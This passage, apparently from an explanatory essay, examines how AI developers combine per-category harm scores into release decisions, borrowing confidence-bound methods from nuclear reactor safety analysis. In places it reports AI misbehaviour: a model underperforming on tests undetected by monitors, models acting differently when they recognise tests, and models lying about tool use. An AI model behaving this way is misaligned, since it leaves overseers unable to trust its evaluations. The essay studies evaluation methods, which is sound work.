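The first column is enough for an analyst who only wants to know whether the reactor stays within fixed limits. Bracketing suits an analyst who wants to publish an upper estimate for each output and be 95% confident that all the estimates are high enough.

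In bracketing, the confidence depends on the correlation. If the outputs are perfectly correlated, 59 runs are enough for any number of them. Nutt and Wallis find a similar pattern in a second formulation, for the coverage of two outputs. When the outputs are very strongly correlated, the problem reduces to that of one output. At the other extreme, when they are so negatively correlated that one run can never meet the criterion for both, the result is the formula behind the coverage column, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1943. Pál and Makai, by contrast, had concluded in 2002 that dependent outputs need more runs than independent ones.

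Part of this disagreement is about what the confidence level refers to. Pál and Makai's applies to their region as a whole, and it holds under any correlation, positive or negative. Nutt and Wallis are right that this region demands more than a rule with a separate criterion for each output, and that strong positive correlation is the easy case. But their reading of the rule is open to dispute, because the rule didn't make clear whether it set separate criteria or a joint requirement. If it set a joint requirement, Pál and Makai are right that no set of separate 95% results is enough.

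The exchange continued in the same journal, where Orechwa (2005) responded to Nutt and Wallis in *Comments on ‘Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes’*. Wallis (2006), in *Evaluating the probability that the outputs of a computer code*, then considered the joint probability that a run meets a whole set of criteria. He derived the confidence in three ways, one of them Bayesian, and each time got the same expression, which does not depend on the number of criteria. He concluded that coverage "solve[s] a different problem" and is unsuitable for this one unless there is only one criterion. Makai objected, and Wallis (2007) responded in *Reply to M. Makai's comments on my paper*.

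Wallis was right on this point, but his result doesn't count against the joint sign test, which has the same property. By 2005 Pál and Makai had come to prefer that test. The two sides were therefore using much the same calculation to decide whether a reactor stays within fixed limits, and Pál and Makai had themselves quoted the remark that "the problem under consideration decides which interpretation we need".

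For AI evaluations, the table suggests that a developer should decide what to publish before choosing a sample size. Stating that the model meets all its limits requires the fewest units. A system card requires more if it gives an upper bound for each harm and readers are meant to rely on all the bounds together.

### Adding up category bounds

An evaluator who has only category results can still put an upper bound on the any-harm rate, because that rate is at most the sum of the category rates. The usual method is a Bonferroni split. With k categories, the evaluator calculates each category's upper bound at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/k instead of 95%, then adds up the bounds. Each bound has at most a 0.05/k chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. If none is, the any-harm rate is no higher than their total. This method, too, is valid under any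 dependence between the categories.

Hu and colleagues' chatbot data show how loose the result can be. With four categories, the confidence level for each is 98.75%. The upper bounds are about 4.2% for hate, 2.4% for self-harm, 6.2% for sexual content and 3.8% for violence. They add up to 16.6%, compared with 12.9% from counting harmful responses directly. Most of the difference arises because the split allows for bad luck in all four categories at once. Overlap explains little of it, because the categories had almost none. With an overall limit of 15%, an evaluator could clear the model using the direct count but not the sum.

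The looseness grows with the number of categories. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the split requires 146 clean runs per output for two outputs, 459 for five and 1,058 for ten, compared with 59 for a joint test. He recommends the method when different analysts test different criteria, perhaps with different simulation programs, so that no joint result exists. AI developers work in much the same way when each of their teams tests one kind of harm.

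The split can be unequal. Mendizábal Sanz's general version depends on the average strictness across the outputs, so an analyst can be stricter on one and more lenient on another. An evaluator with an overall limit of 5% could allow 1% for self-harm advice and 2% each for hate and violence. This gives the graver harm a tighter limit and still keeps the any-harm rate within 5%, provided the evaluator fixes the shares before testing.

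When the evaluator finds no failures, a much tighter bound than Bonferroni's is available. Suppose ten independent prompt sets of 300 units each produce no failures. The Bonferroni bound is 1.75% per category and 17.5% in total. If the category rates add up to s, the chance that all 3,000 units pass is at most (1 − s/10)³⁰⁰⁰, which is reached when the ten rates are equal. It falls below 5% once s exceeds 1.0%, so the evaluator can put the any-harm rate below about 1.0%, the same bound that 300 clean units scored on all ten harms would give. By the same reasoning, three reactor outputs simulated in separate batches need 60 clean runs each, compared with 244 under the Bonferroni split. The joint bound is tighter because it uses all the clean sets together as evidence about the sum, which Bonferroni doesn't do.

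Separate testing still takes 3,000 units to show what joint scoring would show with 300. Both ways of bounding the sum also require every prompt set to be a random sample of the same population. If the developer wrote each set to target one harm, the sum of the failure rates does not bound the any-harm rate in ordinary use.

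## How do current AI evaluations turn several harm scores into one decision?

AI developers publish safety results in system cards but rarely explain how they use the scores to decide whether to release a model. When OpenAI opened a public web page for its safety results, it wrote that it uses them "as one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). The cards do describe what the developers scored and what they compared the scores with, so readers can work out which claims the results can support.

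### Harm categories in system cards

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a safe completion rate for each safety category, which is the share of difficult conversations in which its safety policies do not disallow the model's response and actions. The description does not specify whether a response in the hate set counts as unsafe if it breaks only the self-harm policy. If it does, each score is a joint pass rate across policies for one kind of prompt. If it does not, the test misses failures like the violent answers to nonviolent prompts that Hu and colleagues found.

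OpenAI runs these tests without its products' filters, to check that the model itself "meets our safety bar". It gives no number for that bar, so outsiders can't use the scores to check an each-category or any-harm claim. Instead, OpenAI concludes that Astra did "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. This is a no-decline claim, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a decline it would tolerate.

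Anthropic summarises its results in much the same way. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also finds that model similar overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A tolerance would still allow a slow decline if each model were compared only with the one before it. With a tolerance of two percentage points, five releases in a row could each pass while the last is ten points worse than the original model. Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different objection in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's next system card. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models advance, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. If he is right, the risk in actual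 use can increase even when test scores don't decline.

OpenAI's card includes one joint score, but it covers repeated attacks instead of several harms. Automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model fails if any of a fixed number of attempts gets it to give harmful help. For another test, of malicious instructions hidden in third-party content, OpenAI reports the model's average success rate per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The two kinds of score can differ widely. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 96.23% of them would resist a hundred in a row about 2% of the time, and one that resists 99.79% would do so about 81% of the time.

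### Separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model has capabilities that could help cause a catastrophe, and they link these results to decisions more explicitly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separately assesses three domains against thresholds called High and Critical: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol both reach Critical in cybersecurity and High in the biological and chemical domain, but only Astra reaches High in self-improvement.

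These assessments judge the whole model, and their thresholds are descriptions of what a model can do rather than failure rates. OpenAI says a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An evaluator can't put a binomial confidence bound on a description like this, so someone has to judge whether the test results, taken together, fit it.

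A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, as OpenAI did with both GPT-6.2 models, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore means only that it does not need the extra safeguards in that domain. This is close to an each-category claim, since a low rating in biology does not make up for a high one in cybersecurity. The quoted passage gives no overall rating, so it does not support a claim about the risk of catastrophe from at least one domain.

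Anthropic comes closer to an overall verdict in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On alignment risks, it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The verdict depends partly on judgement about incidents, which a formula for combining test scores would have left out.

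Separate assessments can also share a source of error. If a model deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test, its scores will be too low in every domain. The intersection-union principle's 5% limit on false clearances would no longer hold, because every test would be too easy to pass. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This does not show that the model underperformed in the capability assessments, but it means good results in three domains are not three independent pieces of evidence.

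### Averages and small samples

Other evaluators combine harm scores by a fixed formula, usually an average. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models against ten written safety policies, such as a ban on helping with self-harm. A program called Aymara AI wrote 25 adversarial prompts for each policy, and an AI judge marked each response pass or fail. Average scores ranged from 52.4% for the worst model to 86.2% for the best.

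Such an average supports none of the three claims. A model that passes 24 of 25 prompts on nine policies and fails all 25 on the tenth averages 86.4%, slightly above the best model's average in the study. Scores varied widely between policies, averaging 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation across all 20 models. A rule based on the worst category would at least reveal a low score in one category, and with a limit for every category it would amount to the each-category claim.

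The scores also can't give an any-harm rate, because Contreras ran a separate evaluation for each policy. He notes that misinformation overlaps with unqualified professional advice. A false answer to a medical question could break both policies, but the judge would check it only against the policy the prompt was written to test.

Twenty-five prompts are also too few to support a strict limit. Suppose a model passes all 25 in one category. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

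1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

A perfect score on 25 prompts is consistent with a model that fails on one such prompt in nine. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% would take at least 29 prompts with no failures. A model that fails 5% of the time would get a perfect score in 28% of tests. With one failure in 25, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 17.6%. The same limits apply to any benchmark with categories this small, however many prompts it has in total.

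A single score can also hide a trade-off between kinds of safety. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of the same models on different written principles. They measured everyday harms, such as harassment and help with weapons, partly with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They also measured tendencies that could be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as a desire for more power. Models trained to be subordinate to humans had the least of these tendencies but the most unsafe behaviour in the everyday categories. Whether such a model counts as safer on average depends on the weight given to each kind of harm.

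### Forecasting harm rates from real conversations

Tests with difficult prompts don't measure how often a model causes harm in ordinary use, which is what an any-harm claim to the public would be about. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) try to estimate this before release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations that users had with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next response, and AI graders check it for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

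This approach also produces tests that are harder for a model to recognise than traditional ones. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, the model classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it notices a test therefore has less opportunity to do so in a simulation.

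To check the forecasts, the team ran the same graders on about 700,000 user conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The sample leaves out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. The table gives seven of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something.

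| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Failure rates are far lower in real use than on difficult prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts, about 330 times its rate in real use. Results on difficult prompts also may not show a change in real use. GPT-5.4 and the three models before it all had a 0.0% failure rate on the difficult extremism prompts, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

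Williams and colleagues looked across four GPT-5 models at disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But the simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves could be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 for it, the forecast would have led to a false clearance. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, for instance in how the model's tools worked. Neither a larger sample nor a joint test would fix that.

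The paper reports only a rate for each category, which leaves the overall rate of misbehaviour uncertain. For GPT-5.4, the highest of the 20 rates is 0.32% and they add up to 1.44%, so the share of responses with at least one kind of misbehaviour must be between those two figures. The measured rates would all meet a limit of 0.5% per category, but nobody could tell from them whether the model met an overall limit of 1%. OpenAI could probably find out by counting the responses with any misbehaviour, because the study's definitions use the same sample for every category.

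The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 does not establish a false clearance either. Six of the nine disallowed-content categories that also have difficult prompts became more common in real use, and the sum of the nine rates rose by 22%. But the paper sets no tolerance for such changes. Rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, and users may have asked the two models for different things.

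### The sign-flip test

The team registered its hypotheses in advance. One was that the simulation would forecast category rates better than simply assuming that the new model has the same rates as the old one. Another was that it would do better than forecasts based on the difficult prompts. To test these, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures observed later. If the forecast rate is p and K of N responses fail, the score is

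loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

For each category, the team subtracted the rival forecast's loss from the simulation's loss, then averaged the differences across categories. Lower loss is better, so a negative average favours the simulation.

The sign-flip test checks whether the average could be negative by chance. If neither method is better, each category's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test keeps the sizes of the differences, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many give an average at least as favourable as the real one. Nine categories had difficult prompts, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Of these, 24 were at least as favourable, so p = 24/512, or about 0.047. When the simulation was compared with the assumption of no change across all 20 categories, p was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that the simulation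 was better.

Williams and colleagues do not treat the first result as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, p was 0.006.

The sign-flip test compares the accuracy of two forecasting methods. Despite its name, it has little in common with Pál and Makai's joint sign test, because it involves no safety limits and does not check whether the same response fails in several categories. A forecast can be accurate even for a very unsafe model, so the result supports none of the three claims about GPT-5.4.

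However, the test treats all 512 combinations of signs as equally likely, which assumes that the sign in one category is independent of the signs in the others. The paper does not discuss this assumption. If all nine differences always had the same sign and neither method were better, the simulation would win in all nine categories half the time, but the test would still give that result p = 1/512. Having 700,000 conversations doesn't fix this, because the test's sample is the nine categories.

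The assumption is doubtful here because the same simulated environment produced all the forecasts and the same kind of grader labelled all the responses, so errors could easily affect many categories together. Of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content, eight were too low, two were too high and one was exactly right. This pattern could be chance, but a shared error would also produce it.

The published differences are enough to check how much this matters. Suppose chance affects both categories together in each of three similar pairs: hate with harassment, sexual content with sexual content involving minors, and violent with non-violent wrongdoing. The signs within each pair must then flip together, which leaves six independent flips and 64 combinations. Eight of these are at least as favourable as the real result, so p rises from 0.047 to 0.125. Other pairings would give other values, but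 the evidence for the simulation is clearly weaker if results in similar categories tend to vary together.

The average also gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour. In the comparison with the old model's rates, the difference for fabricated facts was about 700 times as large as for self-harm. The result would hardly have changed if the simulation had forecast self-harm much better or much worse. That may be acceptable when comparing forecasting methods, but an evaluator who combined harm scores this way to clear a model would practically ignore one of the most serious harms.

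### An error budget for unforeseen misbehaviour

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real conversations above a certain rate. Here the team did allow for dependence. It assumed there were at most ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. A Bonferroni split then allows a 0.5% chance of missing each kind.

The team also assumed that its audit, an automated search through the conversations, finds any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour must occur about 20 times on average to have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If the whole 5% budget went to a single kind of misbehaviour, the threshold would be about 0.0022%, so covering ten kinds instead of one raises the threshold only slightly.

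The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which supports the each-category claim that any unforeseen kind occurs in less than 0.00286% of conversations. Ten kinds just below that rate could together affect up to 0.029% of conversations. The team audited conversations that took place after release, so the result could not have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4.

The claim also depends heavily on the audit recognising misbehaviour that nobody has described before. Only one case shows that it can. When the team applied the method to an older model, GPT-5.1, the audit of the simulated conversations found calculator hacking, which was then new. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common. Even a perfect audit would probably miss much rarer failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of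 one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The team suggests that future versions could oversample conversations likely to go wrong, then correct the estimated rates for the oversampling.

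## How strongly are harm scores correlated, and across what?

The 20 misbehaviour rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 add up to 1.44%. The more often a single response misbehaves in several ways, the further the overall rate falls below that sum. Most published correlations between harm scores don't measure this overlap, because they compare something other than responses. There are at least four kinds of correlation, which differ in what counts as one data point.

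| Correlation between | One data point | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the same unit | A response, conversation or agent run | What the any-harm rate of a given model is |
| Category scores across models | A model | Whether a good score on one harm predicts good scores on others |
| Changes in category scores | A training change | Which categories to retest for a no-decline claim |
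| A judge's errors on different harms | A judged response | How far the measured any-harm rate may be from the true one |

Only the correlation within units determines a model's any-harm rate. Suppose three models fail on self-harm advice and on hate at the rates below, and no response fails on both.

| Model | Self-harm advice | Hate | Both in one response | Any-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
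| A | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |

Across the three models, the two category rates have a correlation of 1. Within model C's responses, the correlation between the two kinds of failure is (0 − 0.05²)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about −0.05, the lowest possible value at these rates. An evaluator who took the perfect correlation across models to mean that the same responses fail in both categories would put model C's any-harm rate at 5%, when it is actually 10%.

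Category rates can also move in opposite directions across models while failures are positively correlated within each model. Suppose one model fails on self-harm advice in 2% of responses and on hate in 4%, and another has the reverse rates. Suppose also that in both models, every response that fails on the rarer harm also fails on the more common one. The correlation within each model is then 0.70, and the any-harm rate is 4%, compared with 6% if the failures never overlapped.

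Correlation across models matters directly when the unit of analysis is a whole model, for example when a regulator wants to know what share of new models cross at least one danger threshold.

### Harms in the same response

Overlap and the any-harm rate are linked by a simple identity:

any-harm rate = sum of category rates ÷ average number of harms per failing response

In the ten-row table at the start, six failures fell on four responses, an average of 1.5 per failing response. Dividing the sum of the category failure rates, 60%, by 1.5 gives the overall failure rate of 40%. GPT-5.4 would meet an overall limit of 1% only if its misbehaving responses showed more than 1.44 kinds of misbehaviour each, on average.

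The average was far lower in the chatbot data from Hu and colleagues, where 141 harmful responses received 146 harm labels, or 1.04 each. If the four harms were independent, about 140 responses would be harmful. The harms therefore overlapped about as often as they would by chance.

However, there was little opportunity for the harms to occur together, because each harmful prompt contained only one kind. The annotators labeled 854 prompts as harmful, and the counts for the four categories add up to the same number. Of the 109 harmful responses to these prompts, 102 were harmful in the prompt's own category and seven only in a different one. The study is therefore good evidence that overlap is rare on single-topic prompts, but it has no data on requests that mix harms, such as a violent threat against an ethnic group.

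Older datasets contain more overlap. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked about 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs for 14 harms, on average more than three times each. The answers in the first release all came from one small model, Alpaca-7B. Hate speech and discrimination had a correlation of 0.408, while animal abuse and misinformation had none. If two harms with a correlation of 0.408 each occurred in 1% of a model's responses, about 41% of the responses that failed on one would also fail on the other, and 1.6% of all responses would contain at least one of the two harms, instead of 2%.

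*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor from the same university, has 265,000 question-answer pairs and covers 19 harms. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, but most pairs of harms had low or negative correlations. The team takes these low correlations as a sign that its categories distinguish well between harms. They could also arise because the team generated the prompts for each harm separately. If every answer in a dataset fails on exactly one of 19 equally common harms, any two harms have a correlation of −0.06, regardless of how the model would respond to requests that combine harms.

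The correlation also depends on how finely designers divide harms. Ji, Hong and colleagues noticed that more detailed categories overlapped more. Merging two overlapping categories removes their overlap from the data without changing any responses.

The most recent of these collections is GuardZoo, a benchmark for guardrails, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built it from nine datasets and relabeled all 32,460 samples under 15 harm categories. Three language models labeled each sample, and people decided the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. About 35% of the unsafe samples violate more than one category, even though the team had merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. If a model's failures overlapped this much, its any-harm rate would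 be at most 74% of the sum of its category rates.

In Hu and colleagues' data, at most 3.5% of harmful responses had several harms, a tenth of the share in GuardZoo. GuardZoo's larger number of categories probably explains part of the difference. GuardZoo also mixes single prompts with long conversations and agent runs, which may explain another part, because a longer unit has more chances to contain several harms. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain one harm, another 1% contain a second harm, and none contain both. If responses are independent, about 3.2% of its 20-response conversations will contain both harms, which is nearly one in ten of the conversations with any failure. An evaluator therefore can't apply an overlap measured on single responses to agent runs, or the reverse.

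GuardZoo's 35% is also a share of a curated collection, so it doesn't estimate how often any particular model fails in several ways. Selecting unsafe samples distorts correlations too. If two harms are independent and each occurs in 1% of responses, their correlation among responses with at least one of the harms is −0.99, because nearly all of those responses have exactly one.

The evidence lacks a count of how many harms occur together in each response of a current model, on prompts like those it gets in use. OpenAI's forecasting study has suitable conversations but publishes only one rate per category. GuardZoo includes agent runs but pools them with other samples. Hu and colleagues come closest with a second, public dataset. Six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, answered the same 600 prompts, and the team released a grader's labels on all four harms for each of the 3,600 responses,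 so anyone could count the overlap for each model. But the grader is a language model, and it made many mistakes on responses when the team compared it with human annotators.

### Category scores across models

Much more data exists on how harm scores vary from model to model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of 16 base models to harmful requests in ten languages and 18 harm categories. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations in a dataset. The strongest common pattern was 7.37 times as strong as the next. They conclude that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.31, barely above their threshold of 3 for treating safety as one quantity.

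The judge gave each response a single score for harm of any kind, so these results can't show whether different harms occur in the same response. The category came from the prompt. Some prompts belong to two categories, such as violence and weapons, so the same response counts in both category scores and makes them more alike.

Much of the correlation comes from large differences in overall safety. The least safe configuration gave harmful answers to 28.1% of requests and the safest to 2.3%. After the team removed the effect of each model's overall safety, the average correlation between prompts in different categories was only about 0.004. Overall safety is constant for a single model, so it can't make two harms coincide, but differences between prompts could. For example, a strong jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safety training) might produce an answer with several harms at once.

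The pattern weakens when "safety" includes more than refusing harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusals, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so the models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. A truthfulness factor had almost no correlation (0.01) with how strictly models refused.

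A good refusal score is therefore some evidence about other kinds of refusal but none about truthfulness. Even refusal scores don't always group together. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusals of harmful requests, but AdvBench scores grouped with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench.

Correlation also doesn't measure how high or low the scores are. In Contreras's tests, none of the six models with the highest average scores safely answered most of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. An evaluator could correctly predict which models rank highest in that category and still clear one that usually fails it.

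### Do benchmarks measure the harm they name?

If two benchmarks both have a privacy category, they should roughly agree on which models are worst at privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, checked this for 13 open models and five benchmarks. They used the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959 to find out whether a questionnaire measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Here the traits are harm categories and the methods are benchmarks.

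To test the privacy category, the researchers rank the 13 models on each benchmark that has one, by how often they fail on its privacy prompts. They calculate the rank correlation between every two of these benchmarks and take the average. Then, within each benchmark, they correlate the privacy ranking with the ranking on every other harm, and average those results over the benchmarks. Privacy passes if the first average is higher, meaning that privacy rankings from different benchmarks are, on average, more alike than rankings for privacy and other harms from the same benchmark.

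| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | no |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | no |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | no |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | no |
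| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | no |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | no |

Four of the ten categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, such margins mean very little. A single correlation of 0.8 between 13 pairs of values has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and averaging over benchmarks helps only somewhat because the models are the same each time. The three categories that narrowly fail hardly differ from the four that pass. The last three fail by more than 0.3 each. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory and point out that they matched categories by name, so two benchmarks' privacy categories, for example, may test different things.

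For the each-category claim, this means a developer who shows that a model's privacy failures are below a limit on one benchmark has little reason to expect the same on another. The any-harm claim has a similar problem because it covers only the harms the chosen benchmark counts.

The correlations in the column for different harms within one benchmark, from 0.66 to 0.84, are across models, so they don't measure how much harms overlap in one model's responses. They may be high partly because of which models the researchers chose. Three of the 13 are "abliterated", meaning edited to stop them refusing, and two of those were always among the four least safe. If two models always took the last two places and the other eleven were ranked at random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.39.

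### Changes under training

If training reliably moved several harm scores together, an evaluator testing the no-decline claim could retest a few categories and infer the rest. But each training change gives only one data point per pair of categories, so estimating the correlation would take many changes, with every category scored before and after each one.

Some evidence suggests that safety properties shift together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues cite research which found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. This would explain why removing refusals from a model can make it less safe on many harms at once. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also given harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

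Training can also bring broad improvements. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) examines models trained to make their answers safe instead of just choosing whether to refuse. When these models failed, their answers tended to be less harmful, whether the user's request was malicious, harmless or in between. The results are grouped by the user's intent, so they don't establish that different harms, such as self-harm advice and hate, improved by similar amounts. Ji, Hong and colleagues' training experiments don't establish this either. In one, the trained model's answers were judged more harmless than the original's in 94% of comparisons, with a single verdict covering all 19 harms.

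In other cases, harms moved in opposite directions. In experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, training models to be subordinate reduced their measured desire for power but left them with more everyday unsafe behaviour. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of hate in real conversations more than doubled while the rate for self-harm fell, although differences in what users asked may have contributed.

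An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggests that a change to one category can be hard to see in an overall score. They gave models a hidden instruction saying that the models were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction covered every request, the median safety estimate rose by 1.69 on the study's logarithmic scale. When it covered only the model's weakest harm category, or only requests with a trigger phrase, the estimate rose by 0.24 to 0.35. The experiment used instructions rather than training, but a decline confined to one category could be just as hard to see. Until there is better evidence that categories move together, a developer who claims that safety has not declined in any category has to retest every category.

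### Errors of a shared judge

Within a benchmark, one judge usually scores all the harms, so its mistakes on different harms may also be correlated. The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave the same responses to five judges, each with its own instructions. On one benchmark's prompts, that benchmark's judge marked about 97% of responses as unsafe, while another benchmark's judge marked only 12%. Across the study, changing the judge typically altered a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers consider this comparison suggestive because they tested so few models.

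A shared judge can make harms look correlated across models even if they aren't. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that some judges penalise refusals that come with an explanation, while others accept them. Under a judge that penalises explanations, a model that often explains its refusals would score worse on every harm than one that refuses curtly. This would raise the correlations between different harms on the same benchmark. To pass the multitrait-multimethod test, a category's scores must correlate more strongly across benchmarks than different harms do within one.

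For the any-harm rate, it matters whether a judge makes several mistakes about the same response. Hu and colleagues compared a GPT-5 grader with their human labels on 1,250 responses and four harms, or 5,000 decisions. The grader raised 233 false alarms and missed 76 of the 146 harms. In 143 of the false alarms, the response was safe but contained words associated with harm, for example in an offer of support to someone in crisis. Such a response could easily cause false alarms for both self-harm and violence.

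How often this happened is unknown, because the paper counts errors by category, not by response. There were 118 false alarms for violence, 49 for hate, 43 for self-harm and 23 for sexual content. They could have fallen on as few as 118 responses, if all the rest were on responses also falsely flagged for violence, or on as many as 233, if none overlapped. Human labels have the same problem. In BeaverTails, each crowdworker checked an answer for all 14 harms, and crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe only 82% of the time. A worker who misread an answer could have mislabeled it on several harms at once, which would appear in the data as a correlation between the harms themselves.

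## Does counting every response that fails on any harm solve the problem?

If a judge checks every response for every harm, an evaluator can apply Pál and Makai's joint sign test to a chatbot by counting the responses that fail on at least one harm and putting a binomial bound on their share. This can settle the any-harm claim, but only if the responses are independent, the prompts resemble real use and the judge is accurate. Reactor analysts get independence automatically, but AI evaluators often meet none of these conditions.

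### The joint sign test on 1,000 responses

The evaluator first chooses the unit to count, since the failure rate per response differs from the rate per conversation. Williams and colleagues, for example, counted single responses. The evaluator then writes down what counts as a failure on each harm, the limit on the any-harm rate, the confidence level and the sample size. Next, the evaluator draws a random sample of units from the intended use, scores every unit on every harm, and counts the units with any failure. The evaluator clears the model if the upper confidence bound on the any-harm rate is below the limit.

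Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 independent responses on four harms, with a limit of 1.5% for each.

| Harm | Failures in 1,000 responses | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice | 6 | 1.2% |
| Hate | 5 | 1.0% |
| Violence | 4 | 0.9% |
| Deception | 5 | 1.0% |

Every bound is below 1.5%, so the data support the claim that each category's failure rate is below 1.5%. Suppose the share of responses that fail on at least one harm must also be below 1.5%. The 20 failures could have come from as few as 6 responses or as many as 20.

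| Responses with any failure | Average harms per failing response | 95% upper bound | Below 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.2% | yes |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.4% | yes |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.6% | no |
| 15 | 1.3 | 2.3% | no |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.9% | no |

The model passes only if its failing responses average about 2.5 harms each. In the chatbot data from Hu and colleagues, the average was 1.04. At that average, this model would have 19 failing responses and a bound of 2.8%, so it would probably fail, but we can't be sure from the category totals alone.

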